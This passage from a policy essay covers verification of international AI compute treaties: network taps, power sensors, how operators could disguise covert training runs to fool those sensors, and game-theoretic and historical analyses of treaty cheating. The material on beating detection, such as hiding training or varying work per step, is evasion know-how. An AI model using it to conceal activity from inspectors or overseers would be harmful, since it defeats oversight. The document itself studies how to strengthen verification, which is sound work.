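Generating text requires far less traffic than training. If each chip writes 2,000 text fragments a second, the whole group sends out about half a megabyte a second. A full set of updates for the 400-gigabyte model would take more than eight days to pass through the same connection, and an ordinary training run exchanges such a set about once a second. Even with methods that cut communication a hundredfold, the connection would be far too slow for training.

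Operators could set this up with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to inspect the cables and make sure nobody added more. A group of chips could still train a model by itself. A group of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 128 B200s would take about three. The method is therefore better suited to a limit of 10²⁵ operations or more. Using smaller groups would make a lower limit enforceable, but the largest models would run less efficiently.

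### Reading the power supply

Inspectors could also clamp a sensor around a power cable, where the operator's software cannot interfere with it. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm, because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by a single chip. Their software distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, according to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. An operator could make training harder to detect by adjusting only a small set of extra weights and spreading this training thinly among other work. This reduced the detection rate to between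 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson tried a stricter approach, in which the operator declares every type of work and anything else sets off an alarm. The software learned the current an H200 chip normally draws during inference and while idle. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. A separate test day included 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

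The method depends on recordings that contain only the declared work. When training made up 5 per cent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the software missed the best-disguised training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They would also have to investigate each alarm, since an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson used one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights, and did not test the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's method.

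Putting a sensor on every chip would require millions of sensors, so a meter on a building's main power supply would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter, taking at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step was effective. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the meter caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this disguise also forced the operator to use 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. These results need confirmation at a real data centre, where other work whose power use has a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

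Reinforcement learning could be harder to recognise than the training in these tests. Much of the computation is inference, in which the model generates attempted answers, and its weights are updated in between. An operator could generate the answers at one site and update the weights at a second, smaller site. Inspectors would then have to find the smaller site or trace where the answers went.

A power meter is less useful for measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy needed for each operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose a declared job could plausibly use anything from 60 to 100 units of energy. The operator can do the job for 60 and spend the other 40 on secret work without arousing suspicion. If the chips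 have enough spare time,

largest possible hidden work = energy the inspectors cannot account for ÷ energy per hidden operation

Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, a meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use simpler arithmetic that runs twice as fast. Under the tightest restrictions, which included letting inspectors repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the figure fell to about 6 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that is still the capacity of about 6,000 chips, enough for 10²⁴ operations in five days.

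### How the methods cover each other's gaps

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers. Each could in principle check compliance by itself, but all have weaknesses that other layers could help to cover.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Main weakness | How other layers could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Exactly which code and data a chip used | A flaw or a dishonest manufacturer could falsify the record | Taps and sensors use separate hardware |
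| Network taps | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Some traffic may bypass the taps or be unreadable | Sensors show activity inside the site |
| Power and other physical sensors, with repeated calculations | Whether declared work is genuine and roughly accounts for the chips' activity | Large margins of error | Chip records and taps give more detail |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | A small, loyal team may stay silent | Technical checks do not rely on loyalty |
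| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie convincingly | Inspectors can compare answers with technical records |
| National intelligence | Evidence the operator did not agree to provide | Other states may be unable to check it | Inspectors can follow up a tip at the site |

Inspectors can rerun a sample of declared jobs to check whether they are genuine, but this cannot reveal a job that the operator never declared. Power sensors can detect such extra activity, though they cannot show precisely what it was. Using both methods, inspectors can add up the confirmed jobs and see whether they account for the chips' time and energy.

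Employees could reveal secret work as well as attempts to defeat the equipment, since altering a chip's design or opening sealed cases takes several people. Inspectors could show staff some of their employer's declarations in confidence and ask whether they were true, using a narrow list of questions to protect trade secrets. The published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 list 287 contributors, and those for Google's first Gemini models list 1,254. The number of potential witnesses could fall as AI systems take over more of the programming. Baker and colleagues suggest training those systems to report violations, although an operator could try to remove that behaviour.

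One problem can defeat several methods at once, as in the search for hidden sites. If a manufacturer had secretly altered a type of chip, the chips' attestations could be wrong, and so could the results from a trusted cluster made of the same chips. A state that kept staff away from the inspectors would weaken both interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors should therefore combine methods that would fail for different reasons, such as attestations with power sensors, or a network tap with staff interviews.

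### How soon could inspectors use them?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites and that a treaty would cover military computing. Their plan requires simple monitoring devices in data centres and a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Scher and Thiergart also concluded that most methods needed years of research.

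The experiments of 2026 are encouraging, but they cover small parts of the problem: one chip, a simulated building, or a device that exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network tap to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. A worldwide system would cost far more. Baker and colleagues note that precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, although one per rack of servers would be enough if states accepted larger errors. Specialists would also have to attack the equipment repeatedly to find its weaknesses before rival governments relied on it.

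*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres until the verification tools were ready. Inspectors could easily confirm that a site was off, but businesses would lose the AI services that ran there. Scher and Thiergart suggest that more physical access could instead make up for the missing technology. Inspectors could stay at the largest sites, watch the equipment and examine some of the code. This could begin much sooner, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors close to the secrets that the technology is supposed to protect.

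## When would a state cheat, and how much inspection would it accept?

No inspection system would catch every violation, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to decide how good theirs needs to be. Closer inspection makes cheating riskier, but it also shows each government more of its rival's secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this tradeoff mathematically and compares the model with the history of arms control. Vaynman also co-wrote the study of 24 technologies that predicts a "dead zone" for AI treaties.

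### When cheating pays

The model has two states. One inspects, and the other could secretly build a new weapon. Time passes in short periods. In each period the second state either complies or pays for an attempt at the weapon. If the inspecting state discovers the attempt, the deal ends and both sides behave as they would have without it, which may mean an arms race or war. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal deters secret cheating only if

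δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean:

- τ: the chance, in each period, that the inspecting state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- λ: the chance, in each period, that the attempt succeeds
- k: the cost of one period's attempt
- W: the value to the cheat of having the weapon
- V: the value left to the cheat if the inspecting state catches it
- S: the surplus, meaning how much more the two states have between them with the deal than without it
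- δ: the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, a number below 1

The right-hand side is the expected gain from one attempt, and the left-hand side is the expected loss. The inspecting state can reward compliance with anything up to S, because beyond that it would do better without the deal. A state that cheats loses this reward if the attempt fails and inspectors notice, or if the attempt succeeds, because the other side then learns of the weapon.

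If δ is 0.95, one unit of value in every period, for ever, is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, which is the total the two states have to divide. Suppose an attempt uses up 0.1 units of value and S is 2, so that the conflict or arms race that would follow without a deal destroys a tenth of the total. If λ is 0.1 and W − V is 6, the right-hand side is 0.47 and the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 0.16.

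| Chance of success per period (λ) | Gain from success over getting caught (W − V) | Detection needed per period (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 15 | Above 1, so no inspection is enough |

These numbers are invented, and holding S at 2 is a simplification. If a more powerful weapon also made the race without a treaty more destructive, S would rise and offset some of the temptation to cheat.

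A low chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating because a state that cheats has to escape detection repeatedly. In the first row, inspectors would have about a 60 per cent chance of catching a state that kept trying before it succeeded. That may deter a government that weighs gains against losses, but one that tried anyway would have about a 40 per cent chance of success. A treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic breakout would need a much higher chance of detection than the minimum for deterrence.

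The United States and China could both cheat on an AI treaty. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can each build weapons and inspect the other. The surplus then has to reward both states, so if it is still 2, the detection needed in the first row rises from 0.16 to 0.44 for each side.

### What would make an AI treaty tempting to break?

For AI, W depends on how much a secret lead would be worth. W would be very high if a few months' lead let a country disable its rival's defences or pull too far ahead to be caught. It would be lower if other developers could match a new model within months, as they have so far. Daley thinks a government confident of a permanent lead would refuse even to declare its large training runs, because warning a rival would weaken the advantage.

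A stricter treaty also raises W, the advantage from cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one extra weapon matters less. Similarly, a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would bring a large advantage if everyone else had stopped at 10²⁴. The advantage would be much smaller under Daley's agreement, which lets both countries train models of any size if they declare them.

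Faster research raises λ. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If doubling the speed of research doubled a cheat's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, the detection needed would rise from 0.16 to 0.43.

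METR studied a leading company using its normal computing power, and a secret project would probably have far fewer chips. Faster research could also help the other side respond. But that side would have to discover the violation first, and it would lose more progress with each week of delay than it would if research were slower.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI less well than they fit warships or missiles. The first is that each period is short, so a cheating state can achieve little before the other side reacts. This assumption fails in the last row of the table, where the cheating state has a one in five chance of finishing before anyone can respond, so even certain detection does not deter it. The second is that everyone learns immediately when a state cheats successfully, because a newly armed state wants to use its new bargaining power. A state with a secret AI model could instead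 keep it hidden, use it to speed up research, and continue to collect the treaty's benefits.

### Why a long pause gets harder to police

The temptation to cheat could grow even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months and reaches 16 times its starting level after two years. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models, compared with 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

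Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover a violation. Gan expresses the inspection needed as

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

Here m is the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a continuing violation, and w is the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. T is a country's payoff from cheating successfully, C its payoff if both comply, and R its payoff from an open race. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, inspectors at first have 12 months to discover a violation and need about a one in three chance of doing so. After two years they have less than half that time, and the same chance takes about twice as much inspection.

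In Gan's model, both countries pay for the inspections, and neither will pay more than the agreement is worth to it. At the assumed cost, they would stop paying after 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while a two-month delay in responding to a violation shortens it to 10.9. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. Whatever their values, cheating would become faster every month if a treaty froze training but let the stock of chips grow. Limiting chip production would slow this trend.

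The result also depends on how evenly the two countries are matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection. China has much less AI compute than the United States, so it is less able to break out quickly. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen models is valuable in itself. In the main example, the leader resumes work when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, so a follower that cared only about reaching that stage first would gain nothing by cheating.

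### When inspections expose too much

Gan counts the cost of inspections only in resources. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the larger cost is the information that inspectors pick up about other things. A state might learn enough from inspections to prefer attacking its rival, or racing against it, to keeping the deal. An agreement with inspections therefore has to satisfy a second condition:

1 + δI − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

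I is what the inspecting state could get from a conflict or an arms race by using what its inspectors had learned. The inspected state can break the deal by expelling the inspectors and starting to build. That costs k and leaves it with W if the first attempt succeeds or V if it fails. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states share before either can break the deal. The right-hand side is the total value they can divide, which is 20 in the example. If breaking the deal is worth more than that to the two states combined, no division can satisfy both, and one of them will break it.

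Suppose that, without inspections, a conflict would be worth 14 to the inspecting state and 4 to the other, with the remaining 2 destroyed. With λ at 0.1, W at 10 and V at 4, as in the first row of the table, the condition holds if I is at most about 15.5. Inspections can therefore raise a conflict's value to the inspecting state by 1.5 before the deal fails. If W rises to 19, as in the second row, they can raise it by only 0.6. A more tempting weapon requires more inspection but leaves less room for inspection to expose secrets, and in the last row there is no room.

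The conflict between the two conditions is the transparency-security trade-off expressed mathematically. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of openness would always make a deal possible, however valuable the weapon. This conclusion depends on their assumption that states can react quickly.

The trade-off is more severe for some limits than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a small number of large plants. To check the ban on bomb-making, they would have to visit military bases, because a state could disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspecting a commercial data centre would be like inspecting one of the plants, while inspecting one that does military work would be closer to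 inspecting a base.

### What Iraq would not show

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once the United Nations lifted sanctions, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Many American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there. The security agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons also guarded him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors'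 latest request would endanger the regime.

Koblentz found a good deal of evidence against the more familiar explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons, and none for it. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a complying state can have strong reasons to refuse an inspection. For instance, a government might turn inspectors away from a data centre used by its intelligence services, and its rivals could not tell whether a forbidden training run was under way there.

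### What could be limited without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London treaties that followed had no inspections and did not need them, because battleships took years to build and shipyards could not hide them. The British Admiralty judged that there could be "no real doubt" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss small violations of the weight limits, but these mattered little.

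Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the world wars, but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so inspectors would have had to visit them. Such inspections could work, since the Allies had already used them to enforce Germany's disarmament after the First World War. But Britain did not want inspectors to discover how few weapons and supplies it had. It had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly equipped it was to do so. American officials worried that inspections would reveal the defences of the Philippines to Japan.

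Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that governments could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to recognise, but the economy would have lost the vehicles' value. A flat cap on large training runs would likewise make violations easier to recognise, but would give up the economic value of the runs it prohibited.

The superpowers later found that better technology could replace inspections. The missile freeze they discussed in 1964 failed, but they signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, in 1972. By then missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets, but Coe and Vaynman emphasise that the United States had also acquired spy satellites. Both changes probably helped. The satellites could detect launch silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited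 launchers instead. Another obstacle to the freeze was that it would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States.

Negotiators of an AI treaty could follow this example by limiting only what satellites can already detect, such as very large data centres, and leaving out smaller sites.

### A sensor at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, and satellites could not track them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. Officials in Washington then realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into American factories that worked on stealth aircraft and radar. Critics in the government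 called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

The negotiators eventually agreed on permanent inspections at the gates of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made two missiles that looked much alike, the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages had different dimensions, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the missile's container. Inspectors could use it to tell whether a missile was the banned type while learning very little else about the permitted one.

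A change in Soviet politics also mattered. The head of the general staff warned that foreign inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies decided that the generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and overruled them. Soviet officials remained wary of the scanner, and later complained that its images were a few centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

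The INF Treaty is the most encouraging of these cases for AI because it shows that engineers can narrow what an inspection reveals. The two sides also accepted that inspections would miss some violations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar device that distinguished types of missile by the neutrons they gave off, and notes that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This gap is a serious obstacle to limits on what a model can do, but it matters less for a limit on compute, because a power meter or a network tap would only have to show whether a large training run was under way.

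Coe and Vaynman's history shows that governments in very different circumstances worried about exposing secrets. It does not show how often this worry alone prevented a treaty, because they chose only a few cases, most of which also involved other disputes.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two governments could not agree on how many visits to allow.

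The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how many inspections a year a nuclear test ban should allow. According to TIME magazine, the Soviets offered three in August 1960, when the Americans wanted 20, then withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies". In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador had offered to accept two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number the ambassador had mentioned was eight to ten, and offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.

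By February the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson reported that the government considered this number necessary because a country could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, though critics thought better seismometers had made the demand unwarranted. In April, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the United States and Britain suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

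Daley argues that each government chose its number, three or seven, by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by technical calculation. Suppose seismometers left 20 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give a 15 per cent chance of finding a single secret test, and seven would give 35 per cent. One small test would hardly have changed the balance of power, so by Coe and Vaynman's first condition even a 15 per cent chance might have deterred it.

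Opponents of a treaty can exploit this kind of uncertainty. A country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics of the test ban assumed conditions that would make this easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and how much a cheat would risk. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly. Some objections will expose real flaws, but others will come from people who would reject any treaty and can always think of another way to cheat.

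To make this harder, Daley suggests that experts from both countries test verification methods together before their governments commit to positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and a later treaty used their work, but it took two decades. An AI version would need much shorter cycles.

### A treaty with no inspections

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May 2026, the American think tank R Street Institute published *AI Dialogue with China*, which uses this case to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement. The paper warns that a treaty would restrain the country that obeys it and help the one that cheats.

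R Street's second example is the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan left the treaty system in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the agreed sizes. R Street thinks both problems would be worse with AI because it has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

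The biological case is strong evidence against an AI treaty that nobody can check, but weaker evidence against one with inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, τ was far too low under the biological convention, given the temptation to cheat. R Street's claim about tonnage is too sweeping, since inspectors can count chips and estimate the operations in a training run. The count would be a less stable measure than tonnage, but inspectors would learn much more from it than the convention's members knew about Soviet laboratories. The naval example shows that countries that comply with a treaty also need to be able to resume development quickly if another member leaves.

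The convention's later history shows why governments do not simply add inspectors. After the Soviet programme came to light, the United States could have pressed for routine inspections of Russian laboratories. According to a study that Coe and Vaynman cite, it chose not to, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

### Better analysis finds more secrets

AI could help inspectors by searching satellite images, power readings and chip records for signs of a forbidden training run. Daley argues that the same ability would also help them learn more about everything else. A series of routine reports from a data centre could reveal how often a company runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how dependable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Combined with job advertisements, research papers and shipments of equipment, even a narrow report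 might indicate when a new model was due. The other side could also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

Better analysis raises both τ and I in the two conditions. Daley thinks this could start a vicious circle. A state that fears what its rival might infer will provide less data. The rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more fearful. Better inspection technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

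METR's work at Anthropic shows how sensitive such information already is. Anthropic had invited in METR, an American group, and let it publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector would be much more worrying. However, METR was investigating how fast the company's research was moving, which would reveal more than checking whether a site has exceeded a compute limit.

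Privacy-preserving checks, such as repeating a sample of work in a sealed room, would let inspectors detect cheating with less leakage. Ten "pass" or "fail" answers a day would give them less than half a kilobyte of information a year, far too little to reconstruct a model. Most of the leakage Daley describes would come from the surrounding records: how many chips a site has, when it runs large jobs, and how much power it uses. Rivals can already learn some of this from satellites for the biggest data centres, but the treaty would reveal much more about smaller or military sites.

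Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the inspected state could check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything else. The treaty organisation would also test how much someone could infer by combining many reports. Researchers have reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a determined government. Some information would leak anyway, and cryptography cannot determine how much risk each government should accept.

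An international inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would help if both sides trusted it. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not.

### Would fear of losing control keep states honest?

A government that expects advanced AI to escape its control has less to gain from building it secretly. In the second row of the table, W is 19 and V is 4. If the government believes that a successful breakout has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves it with nothing, the expected value of success falls to 9.5, and the detection needed falls from 0.66 to 0.14. If it puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, the detection needed falls only to 0.56.

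Fear of catastrophe could also increase the surplus from a deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a state loses by abandoning it, which makes the agreement more stable. Gan finds a similar effect when both countries carry out the same verified safety research during a pause. In Gan's main example, the research makes cooperation safer and keeps both countries willing to pay for inspections until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

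Whether a state would cheat depends on what its government believes about the dangers of AI, which its rivals cannot verify. A government might support a treaty because it fears other countries' AI, yet trust its own engineers to keep a secret model under control. Negotiators would be unwise to accept weaker inspections on the assumption that every government is too afraid of AI to cheat.

Too much fear of a race can also weaken deterrence. Gan's model relies on the threat that a country will restart its own development if it catches the other cheating. One version assumes that an open race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, while a full 36-month pause has a 2.3 per cent chance. If the leading country discovered cheating at the start of the pause, it would keep waiting, because joining the race would be more dangerous than losing its lead. The trailing country would know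 this, so no amount of inspection would deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. But as compute grows, the inspections needed cost too much after about ten months. Governments that feared a race this much would need a penalty for cheating that did not require them to resume the race.

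## Can sharing technology keep a rival from racing?

A state has less reason to cheat if complying brings it something it would lose by racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such an exchange between a leader, the state ahead in AI, and a laggard, the state behind. The laggard stops its research, and in return the leader shares some of its older discoveries. The idea comes from the NPT's offer of civilian nuclear technology. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its publisher, the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists no later version on the paper's page.

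### The rules of the game

Both states start with a stock of AI knowledge, counted in separate advances. The gap is the number of advances that only the leader has. The game then goes through a series of rounds:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research may make one advance. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states equally.
3. If an advance crosses a hidden threshold, that state has built "transformative AI" and the race is over. The winner collects a prize in every later round, and the loser suffers a loss in every later round. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, so each new advance beyond the leader's level has the same chance of crossing it.
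4. If nobody has crossed the threshold, the state with more knowledge can give some of it to the other.

Advances are also useful in themselves. The two states split the benefit of every advance they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any advance that it alone has. The leader therefore loses half the benefit of an advance when it shares it. The laggard runs no risk of an accident with the knowledge it receives, because the leader has already tested that knowledge.

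Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes an advance, it hands over one older one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both states race from then on. The leader never shares the advance that crosses the threshold, so the laggard knows from the start that it will lose the final prize. In the meantime it gains knowledge without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

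### An example with numbers

In the paper's main example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing an advance in each round, and each advance at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Accidents from each state's research lower both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a round. An advance is worth 0.9 a round, the prize is worth 1 a round, and the loss takes away 4 a round. Both states value a payoff in the next round at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, so one unit in every later round is worth 19 today.

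Under the bargain, the leader's average gain from one round is

−1 − 0.25 + (0.36 × 0.45 × 19) + (0.04 × 1.9 × 19) = 3.27

Research and accidents reduce the leader's payoff. The leader has a 36 per cent chance of an ordinary advance, worth 0.45 a round after sharing, and a 4 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, worth 0.9 for the advance and 1 for the prize. The game has a 96 per cent chance of continuing to the next round, so the leader's total is 3.27 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or 37.2. The same calculation gives −2.4 for the laggard.

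The leader is most tempted to break the bargain just after making an advance, when it has to give one away. Doing so costs it 0.45 in every round from the next one on, worth 9 in total, which reduces the value of cooperating to 28.2. Stafford and Trager show the outcome as a graph. Applying their rules gives these totals, which leave out the knowledge each state had at the start:

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader races | Laggard complies | Laggard races | Result |
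|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 24.9 | −2.4 | 1.7 | The laggard defects |
| 2 | 28.2 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −4.7 | Both cooperate |
| 3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | −2.4 | −8.2 | The leader defects |

Both sides prefer the bargain only when the gap is two. When the gap is one, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. When the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Even at a gap of two, the laggard expects to lose on balance, but it accepts the bargain because a race would be worse.

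The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the loser of the race loses 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard would accept second place at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from being overtaken that it never shares. Higher stakes can therefore make a bargain possible, but they also change the gaps at which it occurs. If the loser loses 10 a round, the same rules produce a bargain at gaps of three and four but no longer at two, so raising the stakes makes a race between two closely matched states more likely.

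If each advance is worth 1.5 a round instead of 0.9, the leader refuses to share, however large or small its lead. This is a serious problem for AI because its ordinary commercial uses are already valuable. The model's units do not correspond to dollars or months, so we can't use it to tell whether the United States and China are in the range where sharing would work.

### When the laggard is too far behind

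A large lead may discourage a rival from racing, because a state with little hope of winning has little reason to compete. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. It occurs when ordinary advances are worth so little that a distant laggard would not do research even if the leader shared nothing. It can also occur when advances are worth somewhat more but accidents are very harmful. In that case, the leader keeps sharing technology with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, only to stop it from experimenting.

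In other cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small, as in the example, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks" effect. For this to happen, ordinary advances must be valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share. Research must also produce advances quickly, each advance must have only a small chance of crossing the threshold, and the stakes of the final race must be high. The paper derives these conditions partly from numerical calculations, so they are less certain than if they had been fully proved.

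The upper limit on the gap might not be fixed, because a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that is reluctant to join a treaty, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out. In the example, a leader three advances ahead prefers racing by only 0.5, while the laggard gains 5.8 from the bargain. If the laggard paid 0.2 a round, the leader would share at any gap of three or more. But few governments would find it easy to justify paying a rival that remained ahead of them.

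### Why money can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stop. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research, and no court could make it pay the money back.

Regular payments have a different weakness. While the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, the gap grows, and the leader has less reason to pay. If, for example, a laggard five advances behind would give up anyway, the leader would stop paying at a gap of five. The laggard would expect this and start racing at four, while it still had some chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying at three, and so on back to the beginning, so the two would never agree.

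Sharing technology avoids this because the gap between the leader and the laggard stays the same. The laggard can always resume racing from as close behind as it started, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that if ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing can work where money fails.

Money also has advantages. If the payments continue, the growing gap between leader and laggard makes a race less likely to break out after an unexpected event. Money can also work where sharing does not, such as when advances are rare and a laggard can expect many years of payments before it falls too far behind.

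The leader could also offer access to its models over the internet, as under NPT+. Stafford and Trager mention such access in a footnote but do not model it. By their reasoning, it would resemble regular payments more than shared knowledge, because the laggard would learn little about how to build such models itself. The leader could cut off access once the laggard was too far behind to respond. States that were offered such access under an NPT-style treaty would therefore have reason to ask for some technical knowledge too.

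### If one side cannot see the other

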